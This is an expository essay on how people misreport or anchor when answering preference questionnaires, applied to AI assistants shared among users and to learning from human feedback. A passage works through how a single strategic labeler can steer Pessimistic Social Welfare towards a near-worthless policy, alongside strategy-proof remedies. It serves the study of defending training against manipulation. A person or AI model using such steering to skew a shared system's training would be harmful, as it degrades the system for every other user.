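The experiments involved 251 people. In a direct comparison, Prince gave better results than ordinary random payment. The researchers did not test the envelope separately from the wording about instructions, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

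### Too complicated to game?

Some researchers rely on the questionnaire being too complicated to exploit. In *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, Toubia, Johnson and colleagues describe DEEP, a method that picks questions about gambles or delayed payments to learn as much as possible from each answer. They computed every possible path through the questions in advance, which produced a table of 65,535 rows for 16 questions about gambles and one of 1,048,575 rows for 20 questions about delayed payments. Participants might receive one of their choices for real, but they typically finished in about three minutes, far too little time to work out the most profitable lies.

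However, people can try to game a questionnaire without understanding it. They can refuse the first decent offer, as they might when haggling, and in bisection this works. It may not help them in DEEP, but a participant who tries it still gives false answers. Toubia and colleagues also offer their table to anyone who asks, and a computer could search it for the false answers that would benefit a participant most.

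Johnson and colleagues raise a different objection. If an algorithm is too complicated to game, participants also can't check that honesty is in their interest, so they have to trust the experimenter. The envelope lets them see for themselves that honesty is in their interest.

### How often people do it

The little direct evidence available suggests that few people manipulate the questions. Most of it comes from BROAD, a method that picks gambles to find out which theory best describes a person's choices. *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)* (Ray, Golovin and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants would find the method difficult to manipulate, and found no evidence that anyone did.

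*Efficient Methods for Empirical Tests of Behavioural Economics Theories* (Ray, 2015) gives more detail on an experiment with 57 people at two Californian universities, 27 under ordinary conditions and 30 in a condition meant to reveal manipulation. BROAD matched people to theories in similar proportions in both groups, with no statistically significant difference. But with groups this small, a difference in a share near 50% would have to be almost 40 percentage points for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting it.

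Participants also had little to gain from lying. In an earlier version of the BROAD work, from 2012, someone who could foresee all ten questions would have earned only 8% more than someone who took the better option each time. Telling people that they could manipulate the sequence didn't raise their average earnings, and most said they hadn't tried. In the three-question lottery example, a single lie raises the average by 37%, so these results may not apply to plain bisection with real payments.

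The case that people don't game DOSE, the method Chapman and colleagues developed, rests mostly on argument. The survey was short, nobody told participants how it chose the questions, and few of them were likely to have taken part in economic experiments before.

Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026), in *I Choose For You*, cite DOSE and BROAD as evidence that gaming is rare. In their own experiment, with 300 online participants, answers to early questions set the amounts in later ones. They give three reasons for not worrying that participants gamed this link. Participants were unlikely to notice it, because the order of the questions varied and a formula transformed the amounts. The measured preferences looked similar to those in earlier studies. If people treat every question separately, they have no reason to lie.

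The first reason is convincing for a single short session. The comparison with earlier studies would reveal widespread lying, but probably not exaggeration by a few people. The last reason is circular, because someone who treats every question separately isn't trying to steer the later ones.

### When the reward is how an AI system behaves

The user's reward for answering an AI assistant's questions is how the assistant behaves afterwards, not a payment for one answer drawn at random. This is closest to Echenique and Prasad's search, where participants receive the outcome matched to their preferences. For a single spending limit, even bisection gives the user no reason to lie. Suppose the user wants a limit of 40 dollars and the shopping assistant acts only on its final estimate. Honest answers produce a limit within 40 cents of that, and a lie moves it further away. The user gains nothing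 from being asked about 75 and 62.50, the questions that made lying profitable in the lottery example.

Users can have a motive to lie if the assistant stops early to save questions, as in the example with bound queries. Going through every possibility would remove that motive, but it would take 3.2 million questions, which is more than anyone would answer to set up a shopping assistant.

The motive to answer untruthfully also returns if the assistant acts on each answer as it learns. For example, it might offer to buy a keyboard for 50 dollars. The user would be happy with that keyboard but refuses, hoping for a cheaper one, and the assistant finds one for 35. The user saves 15 dollars, but the assistant has wrongly learned that 50 is too much. Next month it may pass over something at that price that the user would have wanted.

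For a personal assistant, the user's future needs, such as replacing printer ink, can take the place of Prince's envelope because they will arise whatever the user answers today. The assistant could make this clear by asking for instructions about real purchases from the past month, such as "If this comes up again, should I buy it without asking?" The user then has a good reason to say what they want. This protection fails if the answers affect the situations. For example, if shops can find out the user's spending limit and raise their prices to match it, the user has a reason to understate it.

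Echenique and Prasad's shrinking payment chances work less well for questionnaires about AI behaviour, because users want an assistant to follow their instructions every time, not one time in 81.

An AI system's complexity offers some protection against strategic answers, because few users know how the system learns. But the experiments lasted minutes, while people may use an assistant for months and discover by trial and error which answers get them what they want. Honest answers also depend on users trusting the company behind the assistant. Someone who suspects that a shopping assistant favours certain shops may understate their spending limit as a precaution, even if honest answers would have served them better.

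## Untruthful answers that steer an AI system shared with others

Someone who has an assistant to themselves has little reason to lie about the spending limit they want. When several people share an assistant, each can move the limit closer to their preference by exaggerating it.

Suppose three housemates, Ana, Ben and Chloe, share a shopping assistant that pays from a joint account. It asks each of them a separate series of yes/no questions, on the usual scale from 0 to 100 dollars, then sets one limit for everyone. Their true limits are 20, 50 and 60 dollars. If they all answer honestly and the assistant takes the average, the shared limit is 43.3 dollars. Chloe finds that too low, so she answers yes to every question. The assistant records her limit as 100 (99.6 after seven questions, to be exact), and the average rises to 56.7. The shared limit is now 3.3 dollars below the one she wants,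 instead of 16.7.

The assistant could instead use the median, the middle of the three recorded limits, which is 50 whether Chloe's recorded limit is 60 or 100.

| Answers | Recorded limits | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 20, 50, 60 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Chloe says yes to everything | 20, 50, 100 | 56.7 | 50 |
| Ana also says no to everything | 0, 50, 100 | 50 | 50 |

In the last row, Ana responds by exaggerating too. The average is then 50, and nobody can get a result they prefer by changing only their own answer, because Ana and Chloe can't exaggerate any further and Ben has exactly what he wants. Averaging happens to give a sensible limit here even when people lie, but the limits recorded for Ana and Chloe are false. If Ana later opened her own account and the assistant used her recorded limit, it would ask her permission for every purchase.

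In a larger group, one person's lie moves the average less. Among 1,000 users, someone in Chloe's position can move it by only 4 cents. But everyone who wants a higher limit has the same small incentive to exaggerate. If a third of the users claimed 100 instead of 60, the average would rise by 13.3 dollars, just as it does among the housemates.

### When the median works

The median is strategy-proof when there is only one quantity to set and each person has one best value and likes other values less the further they are from it. Chloe wants more than 50, but any answer above 50 leaves the median where it is, and an answer below 50 can only lower it. Ana wants less than 50, but she can only raise the median or leave it unchanged. Ben's preferred value is already the median.

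The argument works for any odd number of people. With an even number there are two middle values, and averaging them makes lying worthwhile again. If the limits were 20, 50, 60 and 80, the result would be 55, and the person who wants 60 could get it by claiming 70. The assistant can prevent this by always taking the lower of the two middle values.

The condition on preferences can fail even for a spending limit. Chloe might like 60 best but prefer 20 to 50, because at 50 the assistant keeps buying flimsy printers that just fit the limit, while at 20 it has to ask her. She would gain by claiming a limit of 0 if that moved the median from 50 to 20.

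The median also ignores how far the other people's limits are from it. Ana's true limit could be 0 or 49 and the result would still be 50, even if a 50-dollar purchase would leave her unable to pay her rent. The median is still better than an average of honest answers if every dollar of distance bothers people equally, because the total distance is 40 dollars instead of 46.7. The average is better if their annoyance grows with the square of the distance.

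A strategy-proof rule can still give an inaccurate result. If the questionnaire starts everyone at 70 dollars and the anchoring weight is 0.3, the assistant records limits of 35, 56 and 63 dollars, and the median rises from 50 to 56. The rule also depends on each person having only one vote. If Chloe opened two extra accounts and answered honestly from all three, the recorded limits would be 20, 50, 60, 60 and 60, and the median would be 60.

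People may still exaggerate under the median, as many parents did under a strategy-proof rule in the school-choice experiment. But this need not change the result, since a false 100 from Chloe has the same effect as a true 60.

### Why several settings are harder

A shared assistant usually has more than one setting, and taking the median of each setting separately fails when the settings interact. For example, Chloe may want a spending limit of 60 dollars if the assistant buys only from well-reviewed shops, and 20 dollars otherwise. She then has no single true answer to a question about the limit, and her best answer depends on what she expects the others to say about shops.

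The separate medians may also not form a sensible set of weights. In the heart transplant study, each person had six weights that added up to 1. Suppose three people each cared about only one goal, a different one for each person. Those three goals would each have weights of 1, 0 and 0, and the other three would have only zeros. Every median would then be 0, so the allocation system would give no weight to any goal. An average would give each of the three chosen goals a weight of one third.

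The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, is a more general obstacle. If people may have any preferences over the options, a strategy-proof voting rule must either always follow the same person's preferences or always choose between the same two options. The theorem doesn't rule out using the median to set a single limit, but only because that case restricts which preferences people can have.

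### Feedback from many people

Companies that train language models on people's comparisons face this problem on a large scale. Standard methods pool the comparisons of many people, known as labelers, and Siththaranjan and others found that this amounts to a Borda count. In a Borda count, an option gets a point for every rival a voter ranks below it, so voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

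Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study methods meant to handle labelers who disagree. They describe each possible behaviour by features such as how detailed or friendly a reply is. As in the heart transplant study, a behaviour's value to each labeler is a weighted sum of its features, and the system estimates the weights from that labeler's comparisons. The goal is a policy with the highest average value across all labelers.

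They prove that two recent methods, Pessimistic Social Welfare and MaxMin-RLHF, are not strategy-proof. Their example for Pessimistic Social Welfare has two labelers, one of whom could be said to care only about detail and the other only about friendliness. Style A scores 1/2 on both features, for a total value of 1. Style B scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on friendliness, for a total of 3/4, so the system picks A.

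Now suppose the labeler who wants detail pretends to dislike friendliness just as strongly. According to the recorded answers, A is worth 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 to this labeler and B is still worth 3/4. The totals become 1/2 for A and 3/4 for B, so the system switches to B. The lie leaves this labeler better off by 1/4 and the other worse off by 1/2.

In the worst case, one strategic labeler can make Pessimistic Social Welfare select a policy that is worth almost nothing on average, even though a policy close to the highest possible value exists. The labeler does this by overstating how much they care about a feature that matters to no one, such as a turn of phrase that appears only in the replies they want. The result doesn't establish how much damage a typical dishonest labeler would do.

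Making the method strategy-proof can lead to a worse policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, without further assumptions, any strategy-proof method with k labelers can produce a policy k times worse than the best one. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help. Suppose three labelers each have a favourite style, worth 1 to them and 0 to the others, and a fourth style is worth 0.99 to everyone. A rule that always follows one labeler picks that person's favourite, which is worth 1/3 on average, instead of the style worth 0.99. Choosing the labeler at random gives the same average. With 100 such labelers, the average would be 1/100.

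### A median for many features

The rule that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose gets around this by assuming that the system can set every feature independently, so that any combination of detail and friendliness is possible. It works in four steps:

1. For each labeler, find the weights that make their answers most probable, and a margin of error around them.
2. Take the median weight of each feature across the labelers, for every combination of weights within the margins.
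3. Score each policy by its lowest value under any of these medians.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

To see why exaggerating no longer helps, suppose there are no margins of error and every feature can range from −1 to 1. The best policy sets a feature to 1 if its median weight is positive and to −1 if the median is negative. With an odd number of labelers, the median is positive exactly when most of them have a positive weight. This is therefore a majority vote on each feature, so a labeler who claims a weight of 100 instead of 1 still has only one vote.

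Like a majority vote, it can also override a minority's much stronger preference. If two labelers mildly like formal replies, with a weight of 1 each, and a third detests them, with a weight of −10, the system will write formally. The average of their honest answers is about −2.7, which would have favoured informal replies.

Estimation errors make the rule only approximately strategy-proof. With high probability, the most that labeler i can gain by lying is proportional to

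κᵢ × √(d/n),

leaving out logarithmic terms. Here d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each labeler makes, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound. The factor κᵢ is larger when the comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. They have to cover bad policies as well as good ones, because a lie could steer the system towards any of them.

The loss in quality has a bound too. If labelers answer truthfully, the policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to

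√(d/k) + κ* × k × √(d/n),

where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. More labelers shrink the first term but increase the second. To keep the second term constant when the number of labelers doubles, each of them has to make four times as many comparisons.

The first term shrinks because the median approaches the average as more people take part, but only if preferences are spread fairly evenly on both sides. If a third of a large population detests formal replies ten times as much as everyone else likes them, the median and the average will differ however many people answer.

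These results apply to comparisons fixed in advance, so labelers' answers can't affect which questions they get later. The model also allows only one kind of lie, in which a labeler answers every question as if they had different weights. Further work would be needed to show that the same protection holds for an iterative questionnaire.

### Charging people for their influence

Payments can make even an average strategy-proof. The standard method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, named after three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973. It chooses the option with the lowest total cost to everyone, according to their reports, and then charges each person for the harm their participation does to the others. If their participation helps the others, they receive a payment instead. Person i's payment is

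pᵢ = min over a of Σⱼ≠ᵢ cⱼ(a) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ cⱼ(a*),

where cⱼ(a) is the reported cost of option a to person j, and a* is the chosen option. The first term is what the others would bear if the choice suited only them. The second is what they bear now. A negative pᵢ is a charge.

In the housemates' case, suppose each person minds a shared limit x dollars away from their own as much as losing x²/100 dollars a month. The average of their limits, $43.33, then gives the lowest total annoyance. Without Chloe, the shared limit would be $35, and Ana and Ben's annoyance would total $4.50 a month. Including her raises their total to $5.89, so she pays the difference of $1.39.

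| Chloe's recorded limit | Shared limit | Her annoyance | Her charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (honest) | 43.3 | $2.78 | $1.39 | $4.17 |
| 100 | 56.7 | $0.11 | $9.39 | $9.50 |

Lying gets Chloe a limit she likes better, but the charge outweighs her gain. Whatever she answers, her annoyance and her charge add up to the whole group's annoyance minus $4.50, and she can't change the $4.50. She therefore does best when the group's total annoyance is lowest, and honest answers let the assistant find the limit that achieves this.

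Under VCG, people normally have to state their costs for every option, which is even harder than naming a spending limit. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, use comparisons instead. They apply this to an electricity grid, where the operator needs households to shift their heating or laundry when power is short and wants to cause as little discomfort as possible.

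The operator shows each household K pairs of adjustments and asks which one in each pair it would prefer. The operator chooses pairs that are as informative as possible and fixes them beforehand, so a household can't steer its own later questions. The operator then estimates each household's costs from its answers, chooses the combination of adjustments with the lowest total cost and calculates the VCG payments.

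For this to work, the costs must be a weighted sum of known features, and households must be able to weigh money against discomfort. Any errors in their answers must follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which people are more likely to choose the better option when its advantage is larger. The operator must also know how error-prone each household is. An anchored household would break these assumptions, and the operator would mistake the shift in its answers for a real cost.

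Under the assumptions, Landolt and colleagues prove that with high probability no household can gain more than a small amount ε by any form of lying. An honest household can lose at most ε by taking part, if some option costs it nothing. If everyone is honest, the total cost exceeds the minimum by at most about ε per household. Ignoring logarithmic factors, ε is proportional to d/√K, so quadrupling the number of questions halves it. The proof also requires more than d(d + 1)/2 questions, which is 21 for six features.

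They extend this to repeated rounds, in which the operator alternates between asking questions and using what it has learned. While it asks, it pays every household a fixed sum that covers any possible cost, so the answers don't affect that payment. Over T rounds, the total gain from lying grows no faster than T^(2/3), again ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the average gain per round therefore halves each time the number of rounds grows eightfold.

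In simulations, one household overstated or understated its cost parameters, whose true values lay between 0.1 and 0.5. The table gives the household's largest gain in any run after 1,000 questions. In the pay-as-bid system, the operator pays households the costs it has estimated for them.

| Error in the reported costs | Pay-as-bid | VCG |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | +0.01 |
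| +0.1 | +0.19 | +0.03 |
| +0.2 | +0.22 | +0.01 |

VCG removes nearly all of the gain from exaggerating when each person answers 1,000 questions, but few people would answer that many. Those who finished the heart transplant questionnaire answered about 40. With 40 questions, the bound on the possible gain from lying is five times as large as with 1,000.

Money is the bigger obstacle for AI systems. The housemates' charges add up to $4.33 a month, and the assistant can't simply refund this, because each refund would then depend on what the others pay, which everyone can influence. In other settings the organiser has to put in its own money. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they are often impractical. VCG also treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, which favours people who can easily spare one. A rule that let hospitals pay for more say over who gets a heart would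 be hard to defend, even if it made every hospital honest.

### People who know they are training an AI

This theory doesn't show how often people try to steer a shared AI system, but some do. Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016 and shut it down within 16 hours because users had deliberately taught it to write racist, sexist and anti-Semitic posts.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, recall this case and report two controlled experiments using the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split 10 dollars, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low ones. The lowest offer a person accepts is a threshold, although these experiments presented offers in random order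 rather than searching for it by bisection.

In the first experiment, 213 people each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and a webcam icon reminded them of this in every round. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

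The training group rejected more of the unfair offers, defined as 3 dollars or less. The test results imply a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations, which is modest but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01). Both groups accepted fair offers about equally often. Whether an offer came from an AI or a person made no clear difference.

Rejecting an offer cost participants very little money. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down 3 dollars cost them 15 cents if that round counted, or about 0.6 cents on average. They were promised 15% in the later session, so teaching the AI to make better offers could have earned them more than they lost.

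The second experiment tested this explanation by adding a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would face. This group had 107 people, compared with 127 who would face the AI themselves and a control group of 101 who were told nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and did not differ significantly from each other. This time, both training groups also rejected more offers of 4 dollars, which the researchers had classed as fair.

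*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extends the work to five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that one version left out the webcam icon, in case people were behaving better because they felt watched, and that participants still gave up money to make the AI fairer.

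Participants also played again two or three days later, after the researchers had told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session, which lasted about five minutes, still rejected more unfair offers than those who had not.

In a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) reversed the AI's role. Participants trained an AI to respond to offers, and some would later make offers to it. A selfish participant should accept every offer, since this earns money now and trains the AI to accept low offers later. Across three experiments, participants still rejected unfair offers.

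A follow-up by Treiman, Ho and Kool, *Opting In?* (2026), suggests that the effect depends on people knowing what their data is for. They let some participants choose whether to take part in AI training and whether to read about how it would work. Most agreed to the training, but most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved like people who knew nothing about training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. Because reading was optional, the readers may already have cared more about fairness. In a second experiment, reading times and changes in behaviour were similar whether the information was brief or detailed.

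### A lie or a sincere view?

The participants in these experiments may not have misreported anything, because they could have had one preference about what they would accept for themselves and another about how an AI should behave. Rejecting 2 dollars can mean "I would rather have nothing than 2 dollars" or "An AI shouldn't make offers like this". The training group's extra rejections look false in the first sense, because similar people in the control group took the money, but they may be sincere in the second.

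Chloe says yes to 100 dollars but doesn't want the assistant to spend that much, and she would be unhappy if it followed her answers exactly. By contrast, a participant who rejects every offer below 4 dollars would presumably be content with an AI that never makes such an offer.

Selfishness explains the results poorly, since people did the same when only others would face the AI, and even when accepting would have paid better. They also continued after the training was over, which counts against deliberate lying, because a lie told to train an AI would no longer have a purpose. But people may not have been expressing a considered view either. They may have expected others to train a fair AI for them in return, or formed a habit. The researchers hadn't asked about motives, but in the 2024 university release, Kool says that participants might have followed their natural tendency to reject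 unfair offers without thinking about the consequences.

Participants in the 2023 experiments also didn't know how the AI would learn. An AI that copies what people consider fair would use a rejection differently from one that looks for the lowest offer people will accept. Treiman and colleagues expect people to adapt if they know which one they are training. Someone who thinks 3 dollars is fair might reject it to push the second kind of AI towards offering 5, which would be misreporting in the same sense as Chloe's.

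Whether the shift does harm depends on what the system is for. An AI that makes offers can reasonably learn from people's ideals, but one that predicts what people will accept needs to know how they normally behave. Treiman gives the example of people who drive extra carefully because they are training a self-driving car. In St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that learned only from perfect driving could be more dangerous.

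Strategy-proof rules and VCG payments don't remove this kind of shift, because they only take away the personal gain from lying. Suppose Ben would be comfortable with a limit of 50 dollars but answers 30 because he knows Ana is short of money. His answer is false if the assistant asked "What is your limit?", but true if it asked "What should our limit be?", in which case the median should count it as 30. A shared system therefore has to make clear which question it is asking. Even then, if most people skip the explanation, as they did in the 2026 experiment, it will probably collect a mixture of answers to both.

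## Measuring the two distortions and telling them apart

The basic test for anchoring is to give people different starting values at random and compare the thresholds they end up with. In the shopping example, half the users would start at 10 dollars and half at 70. The anchoring weight is the gap between the groups' average limits divided by the 60 dollars between the starting values, so a gap of 18 dollars means a weight of 0.3.

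The starting values have to be random because a well-designed assistant might otherwise start each user near what they usually spend. People who spend a lot would then start high and end high even if nobody anchored. With random assignment, the two groups differ only by chance, apart from the starting value.

Chance differences can still hide a real effect. Suppose the final limits within each group have a standard deviation of 20 dollars. A study with starting values of 10 and 70 would need about 20 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap of 18 dollars. With starting values of 30 and 50, the same anchoring weight produces a gap of only 6 dollars, which would take about 175 people per group to detect with the same probability. With 20 per group, the study would miss the effect about five times out of six. Even if the two averages came out equal, the anchoring weight could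 still be as high as 0.6, because the margin of error would be about 12 dollars either way.

The Spanish survey on perfect health was large enough to avoid this problem. Burone and Leitner used the yes/no answers of about 1,060 people to find what share would give up more than a quarter of their spending. It was 46% among people who started at a 12.5% cut, 60% among those who started at 25% and 69% among those who started at 50%.

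Random answers can also produce such a gap. Suppose users ignore the numbers they hear and toss a coin to answer every question. Those who start at 70 dollars end up anywhere between 70 and 100 half of the time and anywhere below 70 the other half, for an average of 60. Those who start at 10 end up at 30 on average. The gap of 30 would look like an anchoring weight of 0.5.

Burone and Leitner found that the share of people who chose perfect health in both questions fell from 46% in the low group to 28% in the high group, so people did take the amounts into account. But the amounts were four times as large in the high group, and the other answer patterns showed no clear trend, so some people were probably answering carelessly or saying yes out of habit. Veronesi, Alberini and Cooper (2011), in *Implications of Bid Design and Willingness-To-Pay Distribution for Starting Point Bias*, point out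 that comparing yes answers at the same value can reveal an inconsistency but can't identify its cause.

### Adding a shift to the formula

The economists Cameron and Quiggin found in *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire* (1994) that first answers and follow-up answers imply closely related but different values. Anchoring could explain the difference, and so could haggling over the second price.

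To separate the two, researchers can add a constant to the anchoring formula:

W* = (1 − γ)W + γB + δ

As before, W is the true threshold, B is the starting value and γ is the anchoring weight. The new term, δ, shifts all follow-up answers equally, whatever the starting value. Jennings, Rust and colleagues (2010), in *Testing heterogeneous anchoring and shift effect in double-bounded models*, credit this model to a 2002 paper by Whitehead. Economists usually read a negative δ as a sign of strategic answering and a positive one as a sign of yea-saying.

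Suppose a large group of users start at either 70 or 10 dollars, and their final limits average 44 and 26. The gap is again 18 dollars, so γ is 0.3. To find δ, the researchers also need the average true limit. They estimate it only from the first answers, which the model assumes are honest, by counting how many people said yes at each starting value. If this estimate is 40 dollars, anchoring alone would lead to average final limits of 49 and 31. Both observed averages are 5 dollars lower, so δ is −5.

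Without the first answers, an average true limit of about 33 dollars with no shift would explain the final limits equally well.

Jennings and colleagues applied the model to a 2009 telephone survey of 293 recreational fishers in Tasmania. Interviewers asked the fishers whether they would still have gone on their last trip if it had cost more, with the extra amount drawn at random from six values between 10 and 60 Australian dollars. In the follow-up question, they doubled the amount after a yes and halved it after a no.

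The estimated anchoring weight was 0.45, and δ was +$3.79, meaning that after the first question people acted as if the trip were worth slightly more to them. Haggling would have the opposite effect, and Jennings and colleagues interpret the increase as yea-saying. Average willingness to pay was $81 in this model, compared with $66 in one that ignored both distortions.

Yea-saying doesn't always show up. *A general model of starting point bias* (Chien, Huang and Shaw, 2005) found strong anchoring but no significant yea-saying in a survey about air quality in three Taiwanese cities, using a model that included both.

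### What the shift can hide

Strategic answering isn't the only thing that can move δ. A tired respondent may say no just to end the questions, and one who is annoyed at hearing a second price may refuse it on principle. Either refusal looks like haggling. Yea-saying pushes δ the other way, so if haggling lowers the follow-up answers by 5 dollars and yea-saying raises them by 5, δ is zero and neither effect is noticed.

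Lies can also cancel out. Among the housemates who share an assistant, Chloe exaggerates upwards and Ana downwards. In a large group of people like them, the average shift could be close to zero however much they lie.

The model also can't detect a lie in the first answer. The lottery participant lied only in her first answer, so the model would treat that answer as her true preference and her truthful follow-up answers as the distorted ones.

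Even honest answers can produce a shift if some people anchor more than others. Aprahamian, Chanel and Luchini show this in *Heterogeneous anchoring and the shift effect in iterative valuation questions* (2008). For example, suppose half of the users have a limit of 20 dollars and ignore the starting value, while the other half have a limit of 60 and give it a weight of 0.6:

| | Start at 10 | Start at 70 |
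|---|---|---|
| Limit of 20, weight 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Limit of 60, weight 0.6 | 30 | 66 |
| Average of both halves | 25 | 43 |
| Formula with average limit 40 and weight 0.3 | 31 | 49 |

The averages are 6 dollars below what the formula predicts, so a researcher who assumed everyone anchors equally would find a δ of −6 and suspect haggling. If the people with low limits were the ones who anchored, δ would be +6.

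Jennings and colleagues tried to allow for such differences by giving men and women separate anchoring weights. With this change, δ fell from 3.79 to −0.71 and was no longer significant, although the two weights were almost the same, at 0.42 and 0.38. This result is probably weak evidence about the fishers. A two-weight model should fit the data at least as well as a one-weight model, because the two weights can be equal. The reported fit was worse, so the calculation probably stopped before it reached the best estimates. The same problem affects their comparison of fishers who hold mainstream views of fishing with those who hold less common ones.

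In *A Cautionary Note on Tests for Incentive Incompatibility and Starting-Point Bias*, Aadland and Caplan (2003) object to how Whitehead tested for the two distortions. They show that the estimates can stay wrong no matter how many people take part, unless the researcher builds the assumed form of anchoring into the calculation.

The researcher also has to assume how thresholds are spread across people. In the shopping example, suppose 93% of users said yes to a first question at 10 dollars and 7% said yes at 70. If spending limits follow a bell curve, the average is 40 dollars and δ is −5. But spending limits may well be skewed, with many low values and a few very high ones. If they follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for such data, the same first answers imply an average of about 33 dollars and a δ of practically zero, so the evidence of haggling disappears. The anchoring weight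 is 0.3 either way, because it depends only on the gap between the two groups.

A third group that started at 40 would help settle this. About half of its members should say yes if limits follow the bell curve, but only about a quarter if they follow the lognormal distribution.

### How large do the errors get?

Veronesi and colleagues used simulations to test what happens when researchers ignore anchoring. They created samples of 1,000 artificial respondents whose willingness to pay averaged 10, with a standard deviation of 10. Each respondent got a question about one of five starting amounts, then a follow-up at double or half that amount. Anchoring affected the simulated answers, but the statistical model did not account for it.

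The table gives the error in the estimated average when willingness to pay followed a bell curve:

| Anchoring weight | Starts of 1, 5, 10, 12, 15 | Starts of 1, 5, 10, 15, 25 | Starts of 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2% | −0.1% | +0.2% |
| 0.3 | −1.5% | +6.5% | −16.2% |
| 0.5 | −1.7% | +12.9% | −27.2% |
| 0.7 | −1.7% | +14.9% | −39.3% |
| 0.9 | −7.0% | +8.0% | −49.7% |

In the first design, the starting values lie on both sides of the true average, so people who move up roughly balance those who move down. In the last design, the starting values are all too low, with an average of 4. With a weight of 0.3, the anchoring formula predicts an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. This is 18% below the true average of 10, which is close to the simulated error.

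Balanced starting values prevent bias only in the average. With a weight of 0.3, the first design still underestimated the standard deviation by 24%, because anchoring makes people look more alike than they are. Balancing also doesn't help an assistant that has to find one person's limit, because the errors cancel out only when averaged over many people.

Veronesi and colleagues also checked a common test for anchoring. The researcher adds a separate term for each starting value to the statistical model and tests whether these terms differ from zero. The test should be positive in 5% of samples without anchoring and much more often in samples with it. In the simulations with a bell curve, it was positive in only about 3% to 7% of samples, even at an anchoring weight of 0.9. Veronesi and colleagues conclude that the test is of little use and recommend estimating the anchoring weight directly.

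That result is hard to believe. With a weight of 0.9, nobody who started at 15 would end up below 7.50, while more than half of those who started at 1 would end up below 2. A test comparing about 200 people at each starting value should detect this difference almost every time. The researchers may have miscalculated the test, so the result is a poor reason to stop comparing groups with different starting values.

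The simulations with skewed willingness to pay have a similar problem. Their estimates hardly changed as the weight rose from 0 to 0.9, even though at 0.9 nobody who refused the starting value would then refuse half of it.

The simulations without any anchoring avoid this difficulty, and they show that a wrong assumption about the spread can seriously distort the results. When willingness to pay followed a skewed Weibull distribution but the model assumed a bell curve, the estimated average was 17% to 31% too low. The test also detected anchoring that wasn't there in 11% to 26% of samples, depending on the starting values. A researcher who finds anchoring this way should therefore check whether it remains under other assumptions about the spread.

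### Testing for lies directly

Researchers can change people's reasons to lie and see whether the answers change, instead of inferring strategic answers from a leftover shift. One way is to vary whether the answers have consequences, as the field experiment in *Truth in Consequentiality* and the experiments on people who train AI did.

Real consequences may also change anchoring, as they seemed to do in the deer hunt experiment. Suppose users who start at 70 dollars end at an average of 49 in a hypothetical questionnaire, but at 40 when the assistant will really spend their money. They may have stopped anchoring, or they may be haggling. A second group that starts at 10 dollars and averages 31 in the hypothetical questionnaire can show which. With real money, their average should rise to 40 if anchoring disappears, or fall to 22 if they haggle by the same 9 dollars as the first group.

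Aadland, Caplan and Phillips describe a similar problem with "cheap talk", a script that asks survey respondents to answer as if they really had to pay. They argue that earlier studies misjudged how well these scripts work by ignoring anchoring, and they predict that the scripts will seem more effective at high prices. Their experiment on hypothetical donations is consistent with this prediction. A study that tested an honesty instruction at only one starting value could therefore get a misleading result.

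Another approach is to vary what people know about the procedure. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) did this in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, using a laboratory experiment about beliefs with roughly 60 students in each condition. Students learned the chance that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one, and then had to report that chance. The researchers therefore knew the right answer, which they never do with preferences.

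Under the payment rule, honest answers gave students the best chance of winning, but a slightly false answer reduced that chance very little. If the chance of red was 80%, reporting 80% gave a student an 84% chance of winning 8 dollars, while reporting 70% gave an 83% chance. Students who saw exactly how the payment worked gave more false answers than students who didn't, and their answers moved towards 50%. In another group, who learned about the payment gradually, false answers were rare at first but became as common as among the fully informed students.

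So information can increase false answers even when lying doesn't pay. Some students had probably misunderstood the payment rule, since a calculator that worked out the chance of winning reduced the number of false answers and removed the pull towards 50%. When Danz and colleagues offered students the possible payments directly, without asking about the urns, most didn't choose the one with the highest chance of winning. If researchers explain bisection to half of an assistant's users and those users' answers change, some of the change may likewise come from confusion rather than strategy.

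### Asking the same question outside the sequence

Researchers can ask about 50 dollars again later, on its own, and make clear that nothing else depends on the answer. A user who said no to influence the next question would no longer have a reason to do so. An anchored user would probably still give the shifted answer, at least for a while.

This comparison is flawed because the other questions may change what people want even if nobody lies. Healy discusses this problem in lecture slides from March 2026 and recommends showing everyone the same questions while varying only which answers count.

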